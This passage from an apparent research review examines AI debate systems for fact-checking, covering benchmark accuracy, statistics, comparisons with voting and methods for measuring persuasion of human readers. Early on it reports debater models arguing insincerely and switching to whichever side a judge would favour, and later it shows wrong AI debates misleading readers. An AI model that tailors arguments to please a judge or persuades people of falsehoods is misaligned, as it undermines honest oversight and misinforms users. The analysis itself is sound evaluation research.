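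Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, though they doubt how far the comparison extends to AI. The judge's own opinions may explain the first result. In simultaneous debates, the judge picked the same side of a given question in 84.5% of its verdicts, almost regardless of which model was arguing. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that its prior opinion mattered a lot. If the judge and the debaters tend to share opinions, a model arguing for its own belief will often be arguing for what the judge already believes. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the debates led the judge towards the truth.

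The second result is a problem for D2D's scoring, in which separate judges assess qualities such as clarity and source reliability. The insincere arguments did well on similar qualities. A judge asked only which side is right might be harder to fool.

Letting debaters choose their side, as Irving and colleagues proposed, may not solve this. When Carro and colleagues described the judge as someone who disagreed with the models, the models often switched to the side the judge would like. The judge also favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing of models when that speaker could answer the first within each round.

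In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming and logic problems with answers they could check. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this debate with having the proposer defend its solution unopposed, and scored the judge on how well it recognised both correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models and had no measurable effect for the other two.

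Debate helped only where the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution, and where the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In one pairing where debate did not help, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. The judge seems to have weighed the two sides' claims against each other instead of working through the problem itself.

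Where debate helped, almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Having more text to read did not fully explain the benefit, because on the programming problems, a second adviser arguing independently for its own solution did not help as much as the critic did.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues warn that their test does not apply directly to debates with assigned sides. Still, the result raises a concern about ED2D, in which GPT-4o plays both the debaters and the judges. The debaters are no better than the judges at telling true claims from false ones, so any advantage must come from the retrieved evidence or from the extra work of building a case. The first condition is easier to meet with a human reader, because GPT-4o will often know more about a claim than the reader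 does. The second is harder, because the reader must check the arguments in a long transcript that already includes the verdict.

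## What benchmark tests show about accuracy

Han and colleagues tested ED2D on three labeled datasets and counted how often its verdicts matched the labels. Weibo21 has 4,834 posts from Weibo, about half of them fake. FakeNewsDataset has 932 English news stories, also half fake. Han and colleagues built the third dataset, Snopes25, from 448 claims that Snopes editors had checked between January and June 2025, rating 252 false and 196 true.

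Snopes25 is the most informative of the three test sets because its fact-checks appeared after GPT-4o's training data ended. The other two date from 2021 and 2018, so GPT-4o's training data may have included their items or articles debunking them. GPT-4o could then label those items correctly from memory, which would not help it judge new rumours.

The separation isn't perfect, because a 2025 fact-check can cover something scientists have known for years, as with the toilet-lid claim. But memory does not seem to explain D2D's results. Han and colleagues found that D2D was 83.9% accurate on 596 Chinese news items from January to April 2025, compared with 78.7% for a simpler debate and 74.5% for GPT-4o answering directly. D2D was slightly less accurate on the older Weibo posts, at 82.2%, even after they removed the vague posts and the longest texts. Its accuracy was 78.8% with those included.

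### ED2D's scores

The table gives accuracy in per cent. With a single prompt, GPT-4o gives a verdict directly, while with step-by-step reasoning it writes out its reasoning first. In the two-agent debate, two agents argue for four turns before one judge. RoBERTa is a much smaller language model from 2019, which Han and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples.

| Method | Weibo21 | FakeNewsDataset | Snopes25 |
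|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 67.11 | 66.31 | 60.04 |
| Single prompt with evidence | 74.26 | 73.34 | 69.41 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74.04 | 72.32 | 66.74 |
| Two-agent debate | 77.02 | 74.79 | 68.53 |
| Two-agent debate with evidence | 78.51 | 77.24 | 70.72 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 79.82 | 81.17 | 75.26 |
| D2D | 82.17 | 81.65 | 74.11 |
| ED2D | 83.59 | 84.45 | 77.90 |

ED2D came first on all three sets. The single prompt did very badly on Snopes25, since answering "false" every time would have scored 56.3%.

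RoBERTa labelled about three-quarters of the Snopes claims correctly, slightly more than D2D, even though it doesn't look anything up and has no information about events in 2025. It presumably relied on wording and subject matter, which would mean that the true and false claims in this set tend to differ in those respects. The same differences may explain some of the debate systems' success.

### What evidence adds and what debate adds

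On Snopes25, evidence raised the single prompt's accuracy by 9.4 points but D2D's by only 3.8. D2D beat the single prompt by 14.1 points when neither had evidence, and ED2D beat it by 8.5 points when both had evidence. Debate and evidence each improve accuracy less when the other is present, probably because they correct some of the same mistakes.

The simple two-agent debate looks much less useful when evidence is available. It beat the single prompt by 8.5 points without evidence, but by only 1.3 points, or about six claims, with evidence. Having an opponent may explain little of even the larger lead, because one model reasoning step by step achieved most of the same gain.

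So ED2D's advantage must come from something the simple debate lacks. Han and colleagues looked for it by removing parts of D2D one at a time:

| Change to D2D | Weibo21 | FakeNewsDataset |
|---|---|---|
| Generic profiles instead of specialist ones | −2.8 | −3.1 |
| One continuous discussion instead of stages | −1.8 | −3.3 |
| Judging factuality alone | −3.3 | −4.9 |

Changing the judging stage reduced accuracy the most on both datasets. Han and colleagues then replaced GPT-4o with another model in one stage at a time, using FakeNewsDataset. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of fake items a system catches with the share of its "fake" verdicts that are correct. Changing the model again had the largest effect in the judging stage, where a stronger model, GPT-4.1, raised the score by 3.0 points and a weaker one, GPT-3.5-turbo, lowered it by 6.9. A developer who can afford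 a stronger model for only one stage should probably use it for judging.

### Which leads are secure

With 448 claims, luck in which claims happened to be included can move a score by several points. The 95% margin of error on ED2D's accuracy is

$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{0.779\times 0.221}{448}}\approx 0.038$$

or 3.8 points either way, so its accuracy on similar claims could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 82%. A gap between two methods has a wider margin, about 5.7 points if we treat their scores as coming from separate samples. ED2D's leads over the single prompt with evidence (8.5 points) and the two-agent debate with evidence (7.2) are larger than that. Its leads over D2D (3.8) and RoBERTa (2.6) are not.

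This is a little too strict a test of ED2D's lead, because all the methods judged the same claims. ED2D got 17 more right than D2D. Luck would be a poor explanation if ED2D corrected 17 of D2D's mistakes and made no new ones, but a good one if it corrected 67 and made 50 new ones. The lead is statistically significant only if there were no more than about 75 claims that exactly one of the two systems got right, and the published totals don't show whether that was the case.

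However, ED2D also beat D2D on the other two sets, by 1.4 and 2.8 points. By a rough calculation that treats all these scores as independent, three leads like these would occur by luck less than 1% of the time. Adding evidence to D2D therefore probably helps, but only a little. ED2D's lead over RoBERTa is secure on Weibo21, at 3.8 points on nearly 5,000 posts.

### Results from other debate systems

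Jeong and colleagues tested Tool-MAD on four benchmarks that, unlike ED2D's test sets, allow the answer "not enough information". The table shows average accuracy across the four.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 47.0 | 58.4 |
| Debate without evidence | 52.9 | 45.9 |
| Debate with evidence retrieved once | 68.0 | 56.5 |
| Tool-MAD | 71.0 | 74.0 |

Debate without evidence made one model slightly more accurate and the other much less accurate. According to Jeong and colleagues, such debates often ended in "not enough information" when the agents had too little to go on.

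Most of Tool-MAD's gain with GPT-4o-mini seems to come from its searches. Without search tools, its debaters averaged about 52% accuracy. They averaged about 63% when both had the same tool and 71% when they had different tools.

These results provide less evidence about whether the debate itself was necessary. Jeong and colleagues did test a single GPT-4o-mini agent that could search, but it averaged 44%, below the same model without search, which they attribute to irrelevant or incomplete documents. Outperforming such a weak baseline does little to show that debate was needed.

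AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, was the hardest of the four benchmarks for Tool-MAD, which scored 62% (95% confidence interval 56% to 69%). He and colleagues tested DebateCV, the system with a trained moderator, on 500 AVeriTeC claims and gave every method the same evidence. DebateCV beat the best existing method by 3.0 points (15 claims) when human fact-checkers had chosen the evidence and by 1.8 points (9 claims) when a program had retrieved it.

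### Would a vote do as well?

A debate among fourteen agents uses far more computing than one prompt. A fairer comparison would use the same amount of computing to ask one model the question several times and take the majority answer. Han and colleagues did not include such a vote in their tests of D2D or ED2D, so their results don't show whether arguing helps more than extra attempts would.

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on 300 AVeriTeC claims. They gave every method the same passages, some containing relevant evidence and others written for different claims. They used the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, which is small enough to run on one good computer.

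The Tribunal, a debate-like procedure, is stricter than ED2D. An advocate and a challenger each pick out quotations that bear on the claim, but do not reply to each other. An auditor then decides what each quotation shows, without knowing who offered it or why. A program derives the verdict from the quotations that pass the audit, and gives no verdict if none pass.

| Procedure | Correct out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
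|---|---|---|
| One judge | 186 | 3,754 |
| Majority vote of five | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal | 164 | 17,244 |
| One judge, overruled when the Tribunal reaches a verdict | 195 | about 21,000 |

The vote got 32 more claims right than the Tribunal at about the same cost. The Tribunal's verdicts were correct slightly more often than the single judge's (78% against 75%), but it reached no verdict on 132 claims, 63 of which the single judge had got right. One of these was the claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's economy. The evidence gave figures of 8.2%, 10% and 10.9%, and the auditor agreed that they refuted the claim, but the program discarded this finding because the claim did not name a year.

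That mistake would not have happened in a freer debate, so this is not a direct test of ED2D. The Tribunal seems to have worked about as well as voting when it served as a second opinion. The results also support D2D's finding about judges, since Tribunals with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of claims, even when different models chose the quotations.

Studies of other kinds of question mostly favour voting as well. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and found that debate scored 3.3 to 6.6 points higher than single answers on three of four tasks. With the same budget as debate, a vote among nine independent answers matched it on two of those three tasks and beat it by 2.3 points on the other. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) compared three debating agents with three independent answers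 on commonsense, factual and moral questions. It found no clear difference in 16 of 18 comparisons when no agent had received false information.

One reason may be that debating models seldom change their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had recent models, including GPT-5.6, debate 50 opinion questions. Agents ended with their original answers in 92% to 97% of comparisons. When agents do change their answers, they may converge on a wrong one. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports that three rounds of debate added little accuracy over the initial vote and produced more unanimous wrong answers than letting each agent reconsider alone. This is a problem for fact-checking, since users will naturally take unanimity as a sign of confidence.

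Other results favor debate. Zhao and colleagues gave debate and a vote of 20 answers the same budget, and with Qwen3-4B debate averaged 74.8% across eight sets of questions, compared with 71.6% for the vote. Debate's lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8 without one set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and voting 30%.

*VeRA* (2026) reports a much larger gain. GPT-5.2 judged whether each of 195 proposed answers to mathematics problems was correct. A single judge was right about 73% of the time, barely better than the 70% it would have scored by rejecting every answer. Debate was right 87% to 89% of the time, but it used up to 25 model calls per answer, compared with one for the single judge. Mathematics also suits debate unusually well, because an opponent can point to a faulty step that the judge can check.

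### Unproven claims, rare falsehoods and newer models

Snopes25 contains only claims rated true or false. Snopes also uses ratings such as "unproven" and "mixture", and leaving those claims out makes the task easier. Pavlíček and colleagues note that in a 2025 competition on AVeriTeC, no system scored above 0.1 out of 1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. Models also don't reliably withhold a verdict when they lack evidence. When the researchers removed all the relevant passages, the single judge still gave a definite verdict on 43 of 300 claims, and the Tribunal did so on 38. In one case, the Tribunal rejected the claim that a year of veganism saves 365 animals because a passage about an unrelated story mentioned a prank website called React 365.

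How often a "false" verdict is correct also depends on the proportion of claims that are false. In Snopes25, ED2D correctly labelled 203 of the 252 false claims and 146 of the 196 true ones, so about 80% of its "false" verdicts were correct. If people instead submitted 1,000 claims and only 100 were false, ED2D would, at the same error rates, correctly label about 81 claims false and wrongly label about 230 true ones false. Roughly three-quarters of its "false" verdicts would then be mistakes.

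Han and colleagues' scores also come from GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Newer models would probably raise ED2D's accuracy, as GPT-4.1 did for D2D's judges, but this is not guaranteed. In Pavlíček and colleagues' test, the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 got 156 claims right as a single judge, 30 fewer than the smaller version. It often answered "not enough information" where the human label was more definite. For instance, it did not confirm that two named men had gone to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque, because the passage about the prison sentence did not name them. The researchers had developed their instructions on the smaller model, which may have put the larger one at a disadvantage.

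Debate may also add less when the model is better. *More Debate, Same Evidence* compared a panel of three GPT-5.5 agents with GPT-5 mini working alone on six sets of claims and AI-written answers. The panel's accuracy ranged from 4.4 points lower to 8.5 points higher, with the largest gain on VitaminC, a set of claims about Wikipedia articles with small factual edits. But the panel scored 1.3 points lower on VitaminC than a reasoning model working alone, which scored 90.9%. ED2D's lead over a single prompt with evidence could also disappear if the single prompt were given to a better model.

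## How persuasion is measured

The same debate can appear to succeed or fail depending on what researchers ask its readers. *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions* (2023) points out that an intervention may change one outcome without changing another.

### What researchers ask people

The simplest way to measure persuasion is to ask people whether a claim is true or false. Han and colleagues asked each participant this about 20 claims and paid bonuses for correct answers. The resulting accuracy score is easy to interpret, but it misses changes in confidence that don't change the answer. Someone who goes from 95% sure of a false claim to 55% sure still counts as wrong. The bonuses discourage careless answers, but they also give people a reason to copy a verdict they think is probably right, whether or not the arguments convinced them.

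A belief scale picks up smaller changes. Han and colleagues used one from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories and measured belief on a slider from 0 to 100. People use such scales differently, so two people with the same degree of belief may answer 70 and 85.

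Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked participants to judge claims true or false and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. These ratings can show whether people become more confident only when they are right or regardless of whether they are right. A person choosing between two answers should be at least 50% confident in the one they pick, but some participants gave ratings below 40. They may have been reporting a general feeling of sureness rather than a probability.

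Belief matters partly because people pass on what they believe, so many researchers also ask participants how likely they are to share a claim. Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys*, compared 993 people's answers with how often 67 headlines were shared on Twitter. The correlation was 0.44, and an increase of 20 percentage points in the proportion of people who said they would share a headline was associated with about ten times as many shares on Twitter. This is decent evidence that sharing intentions can indicate which headlines are likely to spread. It doesn't show that the people who said they would share a headline did so, or that a message which lowers intentions would lower real sharing by a similar amount. Researchers need experiments on the platform itself to measure a message's effect on real sharing.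 Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, ran two advertising campaigns aimed at 967,640 Twitter users to study what people shared afterwards.

A sharing question also leaves out what the person would say about the claim, since people can share a rumour in order to mock it. Costello and colleagues therefore had participants write a mock social media post before and after the conversation and say how likely they would be to publish it. Language models rated each post's stance from 0 (against the conspiracy theory) to 100 (for it), and the researchers calculated

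$$\text{post score} = (\text{stance}-50)\times\text{probability of sharing}$$

A post with a stance of 80 and a 60% chance of publication scores (80 − 50) × 0.6 = 18. A more extreme post that its writer would never publish scores 0. This score reflects what other people would see more closely than a belief rating does, although the post is hypothetical.

None of these measures shows whether people have become better at judging claims by themselves, so researchers also test them on new claims without help. Han and colleagues did this once, with ten new claims at the end of the session. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, did it three times over a month. In each session, participants judged four news items alone, discussed them with a chatbot, judged them again, and then judged four new items alone. Accuracy was about 21 points higher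 with the chatbot's help, but unaided accuracy on the new items fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last. Every participant used the chatbot, so we don't know how much their scores would have changed over a month of the same task without it. Han and colleagues had a control group that never saw an explanation, which makes their results easier to interpret, but they didn't test participants in later weeks.

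### Choosing a comparison

People's answers can drift between two questions even if nobody tries to persuade them. The usual remedy is to assign people at random to a treatment group or a control group and subtract the control group's change:

$$\text{mean effect} = (\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{treatment}} - (\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose average belief in a rumour falls from 60 to 45 among people who read a debate, and from 60 to 57 among people who don't. The effect is −15 − (−3), or −12 points.

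Costello and colleagues had no control group because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change in people who talked to the AI about something unrelated. Their design can still compare arguing for the theory with arguing against it, even if everyone's belief shifts equally. If everyone's belief rose by two points for unrelated reasons, arguing for the theory would look two points more effective than it was and arguing against it two points less effective, but the difference between the two groups would stay the same.

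Han and colleagues had a control group but questioned people only once, after they had seen the material. Random assignment makes the comparison fair on average, but the result is much less precise than if people had also been questioned beforehand, because their initial beliefs differ a lot. If answers before and after have a correlation of *r*, adjusting for the earlier answers multiplies the number of participants needed by roughly 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.8, a study that needed 1,000 people would need about 360.

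Researchers have worried that asking people the same question twice makes them stick to their first answer. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) tested this with six well-known experiments on 13,163 Americans, varying whether they were asked once or twice. Asking twice made the effects slightly smaller, but the gain in precision usually outweighed this, even when the two questions were close together.

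Researchers can use a control group that sees nothing to test whether a debate has an effect, but not whether that effect depends on the debate format. Rahman and colleagues compared debate with a single adviser, who argued for the correct answer half the time. This comparison is a good test of whether an opponent protects people from a misleading adviser, but a weaker test of whether debate works better than an ordinary chatbot, since a chatbot free to choose its own answer would probably be right more than half the time.

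The people judging the debates in that experiment were also more practised, and probably more careful, than the single-adviser group. All 68 participants worked with the single adviser first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Measuring accuracy before and after each session accounts for what participants already knew, but not for how well they handled arguments. Randomly assigning participants to the debates or the single adviser would have accounted for both.

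Han and colleagues compare ED2D's debate transcripts with Snopes articles, which are a realistic standard. But the transcripts differ from the articles in length, style and authorship, so even if both were equally persuasive, we could not tell whether readers benefited from seeing both sides. The study had no group that saw only ED2D's verdict and evidence, which would have helped answer this.

### Comparing effects measured on different scales

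An effect of 12 points on a 100-point slider is hard to compare with an effect of 0.6 on a 7-point scale. Researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers are spread. Hedges *g* does this with a small correction for sample size:

$$g=\left(1-\frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}\right)\times\frac{\text{difference in means}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

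Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups. With 25 people in each, a difference of 12 points and a standard deviation of 24, *g* is 0.984 × 0.5, or 0.49.

The measured effect depends heavily on who took part. In their first study, Costello and colleagues found that having an AI argue against a conspiracy theory lowered belief by 12.1 points from an average of 55, which they report as both a 22% fall and a *g* of 1.06. That *g* implies a standard deviation of about 11 points, which is small because they admitted only people whose belief started between 25 and 75. In a population with a standard deviation of 30, the same 12.1 points would give a *g* of about 0.4. The 12.1 points, the 22% and the *g* of 1.06 are all correct, but each on its own could give a reader quite a different impression of how persuasive the AI was.

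### Why the test must include true claims

Suppose a message makes people distrust everything they read. Their belief in false claims will fall, and a researcher who tested only false claims would call it a success. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, recommend using discernment instead:

$$\text{discernment} = \text{mean belief in true claims} - \text{mean belief in false claims}$$

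In this invented example, two messages lower belief in false claims by the same amount:

| | True claims | False claims | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Message explaining an error | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Message spreading general doubt | 60 | 30 | 30 |

Only the first message helps people tell true news from false. The second may do harm, because most news that people see is true. In a feed with 95 true posts and 5 false ones, it would lower belief in all 100 posts by ten points, which is the wrong direction for 95 of them.

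Guay and colleagues reanalysed seven studies and found cases in which an intervention significantly lowered ratings of false headlines but lowered ratings of true ones equally, so discernment did not change.

Discernment alone also doesn't show whether people believe false claims less. It rises by ten points if belief in false claims falls by ten, but also if it rises by ten and belief in true claims rises by 20. Guay and colleagues therefore recommend looking at discernment first and then at true and false claims separately. The formula also treats believing a false claim as equally bad as disbelieving a true one. Researchers who disagree can weight the two mistakes differently, but should say so before they collect the data.

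Studies of debate also need to check whether reading debates makes people more cynical in general. Han and colleagues showed people debates about both true and false claims, but each debate came with a verdict, so readers knew which way to change their beliefs. General cynicism should also affect how people judge claims they haven't seen debated, so the unaided test on new claims can detect it, as long as some of those claims are true.

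### Scoring confidence

Rahman and colleagues measured whether confidence moved towards the truth. They describe their "truth-aligned confidence shift" in words, and a formula that fits the description gives each answer a positive score if it is right and a negative one if it is wrong:

$$\text{shift}=\text{mean}(s_{\text{after}}-s_{\text{before}}),\qquad s=\begin{cases}+\text{confidence} & \text{if right}\\-\text{confidence} & \text{if wrong}\end{cases}$$

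A person who starts out wrong with 60% confidence and ends up right with 50% confidence moves from a score of −60 to +50, a shift of +110. Another person who stays right but drops from 80% to 70% confidence shifts by −10. The average shift is +50.

The second person loses points for becoming less sure, even if the claim really was doubtful. More generally, this measure rewards overconfidence, because anyone who is right more often than not gets the best average score by always claiming 100%. The Brier score avoids this. It is the average squared gap between confidence, written as a number *f* from 0 to 1, and the outcome *o*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

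$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. For example, suppose two people each answer three questions and get two right. One is 100% confident every time and scores (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.33. The other is 67% confident every time and scores (0.11 + 0.11 + 0.45)/3, or 0.22. The second person gets the better Brier score because their confidence matches their record, while the first would get the better truth-aligned score.

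Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. Rahman and colleagues' participants scored about 0.27 before hearing from any AI, so their confidence ratings were slightly less accurate than answering 50% every time, though this may be partly because some people did not treat the scale as a probability.

### Participants who guess the purpose

People who work out what a study is for may give the answers they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. This seems a particular risk here, because a participant who rates a belief, watches an AI argue against it and then rates it again can easily guess the study's purpose.

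Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether participants change their answers to match what researchers expect. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. Telling them did not change the results. Even paying people to confirm the hypothesis had no detectable effect on average, although it did in some cases.

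*Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a blog post, offers a less reassuring explanation, that participants may not have read the instructions closely enough to act on them. If so, the result may not apply to AI persuasion studies, which often exclude inattentive people and ask the rest to spend several minutes in conversation. Mummolo and Peterson's reasons for optimism also apply less well to these studies. They argue that participants in a typical survey experiment see only one condition and can't easily infer the design. The aim of an AI instructed to persuade, however, is fairly obvious.

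Researchers can estimate how much demand effects could distort a result by creating them on purpose. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) developed this method with economic games. Suppose that, after reading a debate, people give an average rating of 50 when the researchers hint that they want high ratings and 46 when they hint that they want low ones, while the control group averages 60 and 57 under the same hints. If the hints are at least as strong as any pressure people normally feel, the true effect lies between 46 − 60 = −14 and 50 − 57 = −7. Demand could then change the size of the effect but not account for all of it.

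*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that these effects are likely limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. Costello and colleagues add an argument from their own data: promoting a conspiracy theory raised participants' belief in it but had little effect on their mock posts, and a wish to please the researchers should have affected both. This is suggestive, but participants might be willing to move a slider to please a researcher and still not want to write something embarrassing.

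### Effects measured only minutes later

Han and colleagues took all their measurements right after the debate, when readers could simply repeat the verdict from memory. Asking again after a delay addresses this problem. Wahlheim and colleagues did this with corrected headlines, after a week and after a month.

Delays lead some participants to drop out. Rani and colleagues recruited 105 participants, but 28 left before the end and 10 failed attention checks, so the results describe the remaining 67. If people who find a task frustrating leave one group more often than another, the groups are no longer comparable. Researchers should therefore report dropout separately for each condition. Costello and colleagues did this and found no difference in dropout between conditions.

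Ethics limits what researchers can measure about false messages. Costello and colleagues corrected everyone the AI had argued into a conspiracy theory before they left the study, so their experiments can't show how long the false belief would have lasted.

### Claims the researchers chose

The choice of claims can decide the result. Rani and colleagues started with 55 news items and removed the six (about 11%) that their chatbot misjudged, so participants never saw its mistakes. Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o to help select 121 COVID-19 claims whose false versions sounded plausible. Such claims leave room for debate to improve people's judgments, so the benefit might be smaller for claims that most people already judge correctly.

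Researchers can let participants choose the claims, so that the topics are ones they have already thought about. Costello and colleagues asked each person to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, which yielded a wide range of topics. But people who are unsure may be unusually easy to persuade, so the result may not apply to committed believers.

Researchers who choose the claims themselves can use many claims and account for differences between them in the analysis. Han and colleagues used a statistical model that accounted for differences between claims and between participants. Without such a model, one unusually persuasive debate that many people read could look like strong evidence that debates in general are persuasive.

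### Samples too small to show a tie

Han and colleagues describe ED2D's correct debates as "comparable" in persuasive effect to the Snopes articles. Failing to find a difference is not enough to establish this, because a small study can easily miss one. With 25 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups' averages is roughly

$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{1}{25}+\frac{1}{25}}\approx 0.55$$

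standard deviations. Even if the two averages came out identical, the experts could still be better by half a standard deviation, which would be a large advantage. Cutting the margin to 0.2 would take about 190 people per group.

The remedy is an equivalence test, in which researchers decide in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Han and colleagues do not report one, but Costello and colleagues give the bounds needed for it. In their first study, with 1,092 people, the difference between arguing for and against a conspiracy theory had a 95% interval from −0.95 to 4.01 points, so they could rule out a gap of much more than four points in either direction.

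### AI models in place of people

Recruiting hundreds of people is slow and expensive, so researchers sometimes use language models as the audience instead. Rahman and colleagues tested this by giving AI judges the same claims and the same debates or advice that people had seen. The AI judges' verdicts matched the person's in 52% to 68% of cases, where chance would give 50%. Giving each model a person's age, politics and views on COVID-19 raised agreement from 52% to 65% for the single adviser, but made no real difference for debate. Two people would also disagree some of the time, so agreement need not reach 100%, but these figures are too low to treat a change in an AI judge's verdict as evidence of how a human reader's view would change.

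Models may be more useful for coding what people write. The five models that rated Costello and colleagues' mock posts gave similar ratings, with an average correlation of 0.92. Their combined rating had a lower correlation, 0.77, with the judgments of a researcher who read 150 posts without seeing the models' answers. Models can misread a post in the same way, so their ratings need to be checked against a person's even when they agree.

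## What happened when people read the debates

To test ED2D on readers, Han and colleagues split 200 native English speakers into two cohorts of 100. One cohort saw only claims that ED2D had judged correctly, and the other saw only claims it had misjudged. Within each cohort, 25 people saw the claims alone, 25 saw them with ED2D's verdict, transcript and evidence, 25 saw them with the Snopes article, and 25 saw them with both. Everyone judged ten true and ten false claims, after a warning that some explanations might be AI-generated and unreliable.

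The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | ED2D right: false claims | ED2D right: true claims | ED2D wrong: false claims | ED2D wrong: true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 63.6 | 67.4 | 59.6 | 68.8 |
| ED2D | 80.4 | 81.2 | 42.0 | 52.0 |
| Snopes | 85.6 | 88.8 | 81.2 | 82.8 |
| Both | 88.0 | 92.4 | 68.0 | 75.6 |

(The 67.4 is probably a small misprint. Each group gave 250 answers about true claims, and no whole number of them comes to 67.4%.)

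Debates that reached the correct verdict raised readers' accuracy by 16.8 percentage points on false claims and 13.8 on true ones. Debates that reached the wrong verdict lowered it by 17.6 points on false claims and 16.8 on true ones. Readers didn't just copy the verdict, because they averaged about 81% accuracy after correct debates and 47% after wrong ones. If they had copied it, they would have scored 100% and 0%.

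Readers resisted wrong debates somewhat better than correct ones. The benefit and the harm look about equal in percentage points, but there was more room for harm. Without help, people in the first cohort misjudged 36.4% of the false claims, and a correct debate reduced that error rate by a little under half. In the second cohort, people without help judged 59.6% of the false claims correctly, and a wrong debate removed about 30% of those correct answers. For true claims, a correct debate reduced errors by 42%, and a wrong debate removed 24% of correct answers. The wrong arguments may have been weaker, as the theory of debate predicts, or people who already knew the answer may have been hard to move.

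Readers also gave more weight to Snopes when the two sources disagreed. If the separate effects of ED2D and Snopes had added up, people who saw both would have scored 63.6% on false claims and 66.0% on true ones. They scored 68.0% and 75.6%, better than people who saw no explanation but well below those who saw only Snopes.

### Belief and willingness to share

Participants also rated their belief in each claim and their willingness to share it, both from 1 to 7. The table also gives discernment (belief in true claims minus belief in false ones).

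| | Belief: false | Belief: true | Discernment | Sharing: false | Sharing: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ED2D right** | | | | | |
| No explanation | 3.46 | 3.56 | 0.10 | 3.15 | 3.06 |
| ED2D | 2.85 | 4.70 | 1.85 | 2.84 | 4.32 |
| Snopes | 2.77 | 5.05 | 2.28 | 2.55 | 4.55 |
| Both | 2.40 | 5.13 | 2.73 | 2.53 | 4.59 |
| **ED2D wrong** | | | | | |
| No explanation | 3.80 | 4.28 | 0.48 | 3.09 | 3.95 |
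| ED2D | 4.44 | 2.95 | −1.49 | 3.55 | 3.07 |
| Snopes | 2.97 | 4.44 | 1.47 | 2.86 | 4.20 |
| Both | 3.35 | 4.05 | 0.70 | 2.95 | 4.12 |

When ED2D was wrong, discernment became negative, meaning its readers believed the false claims more than the true ones. Adding a wrong debate to a Snopes article cut discernment by about half.

The debates were weakest at discouraging people from sharing false claims, which is arguably what a platform would want most. A correct debate lowered willingness to share them by 0.31 points, about half the 0.60-point drop from a Snopes article. A wrong debate raised willingness to share them by 0.46 points.

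The belief ratings for true claims need some caution. In the first cohort, the control group, which saw no explanations, judged 67% of true claims and only 36% of false claims to be true, yet gave both kinds almost the same belief rating (3.56 and 3.46). These results are hard to reconcile. The low rating for true claims also makes the explanations look more effective. A correct debate appears to have raised belief in true claims by 1.14 points, but the gain would have been only 0.42 if the control group had rated them at 4.28, as the second cohort's control group did.

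Participants also rated how well each claim fitted their personal values. A correct debate raised this rating for true claims from 3.40 to 4.42, almost as much as it raised belief. Evidence that a claim is true shouldn't much change how well it fits someone's values, so people may have given similar answers to every question about a claim. If so, the sharing ratings add little to the belief ratings.

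### Does the benefit outweigh the harm?

Han and colleagues report the two cohorts separately, but someone using ED2D would get a mixture of right and wrong verdicts. We can estimate the overall effect by weighting the two results by how often ED2D was right, which was for 203 of the 252 false claims in Snopes25 (80.6%) and 146 of the 196 true ones (74.5%). This calculation is not in their paper. If *h* is the proportion of verdicts that are right,

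$$\text{net effect}=h\times(\text{effect when right})+(1-h)\times(\text{effect when wrong})$$

For false claims, this gives 0.806 × 16.8 − 0.194 × 17.6, or about 10 points. The table shows the percentage-point gain in accuracy over having no explanation.

| | False claims | True claims |
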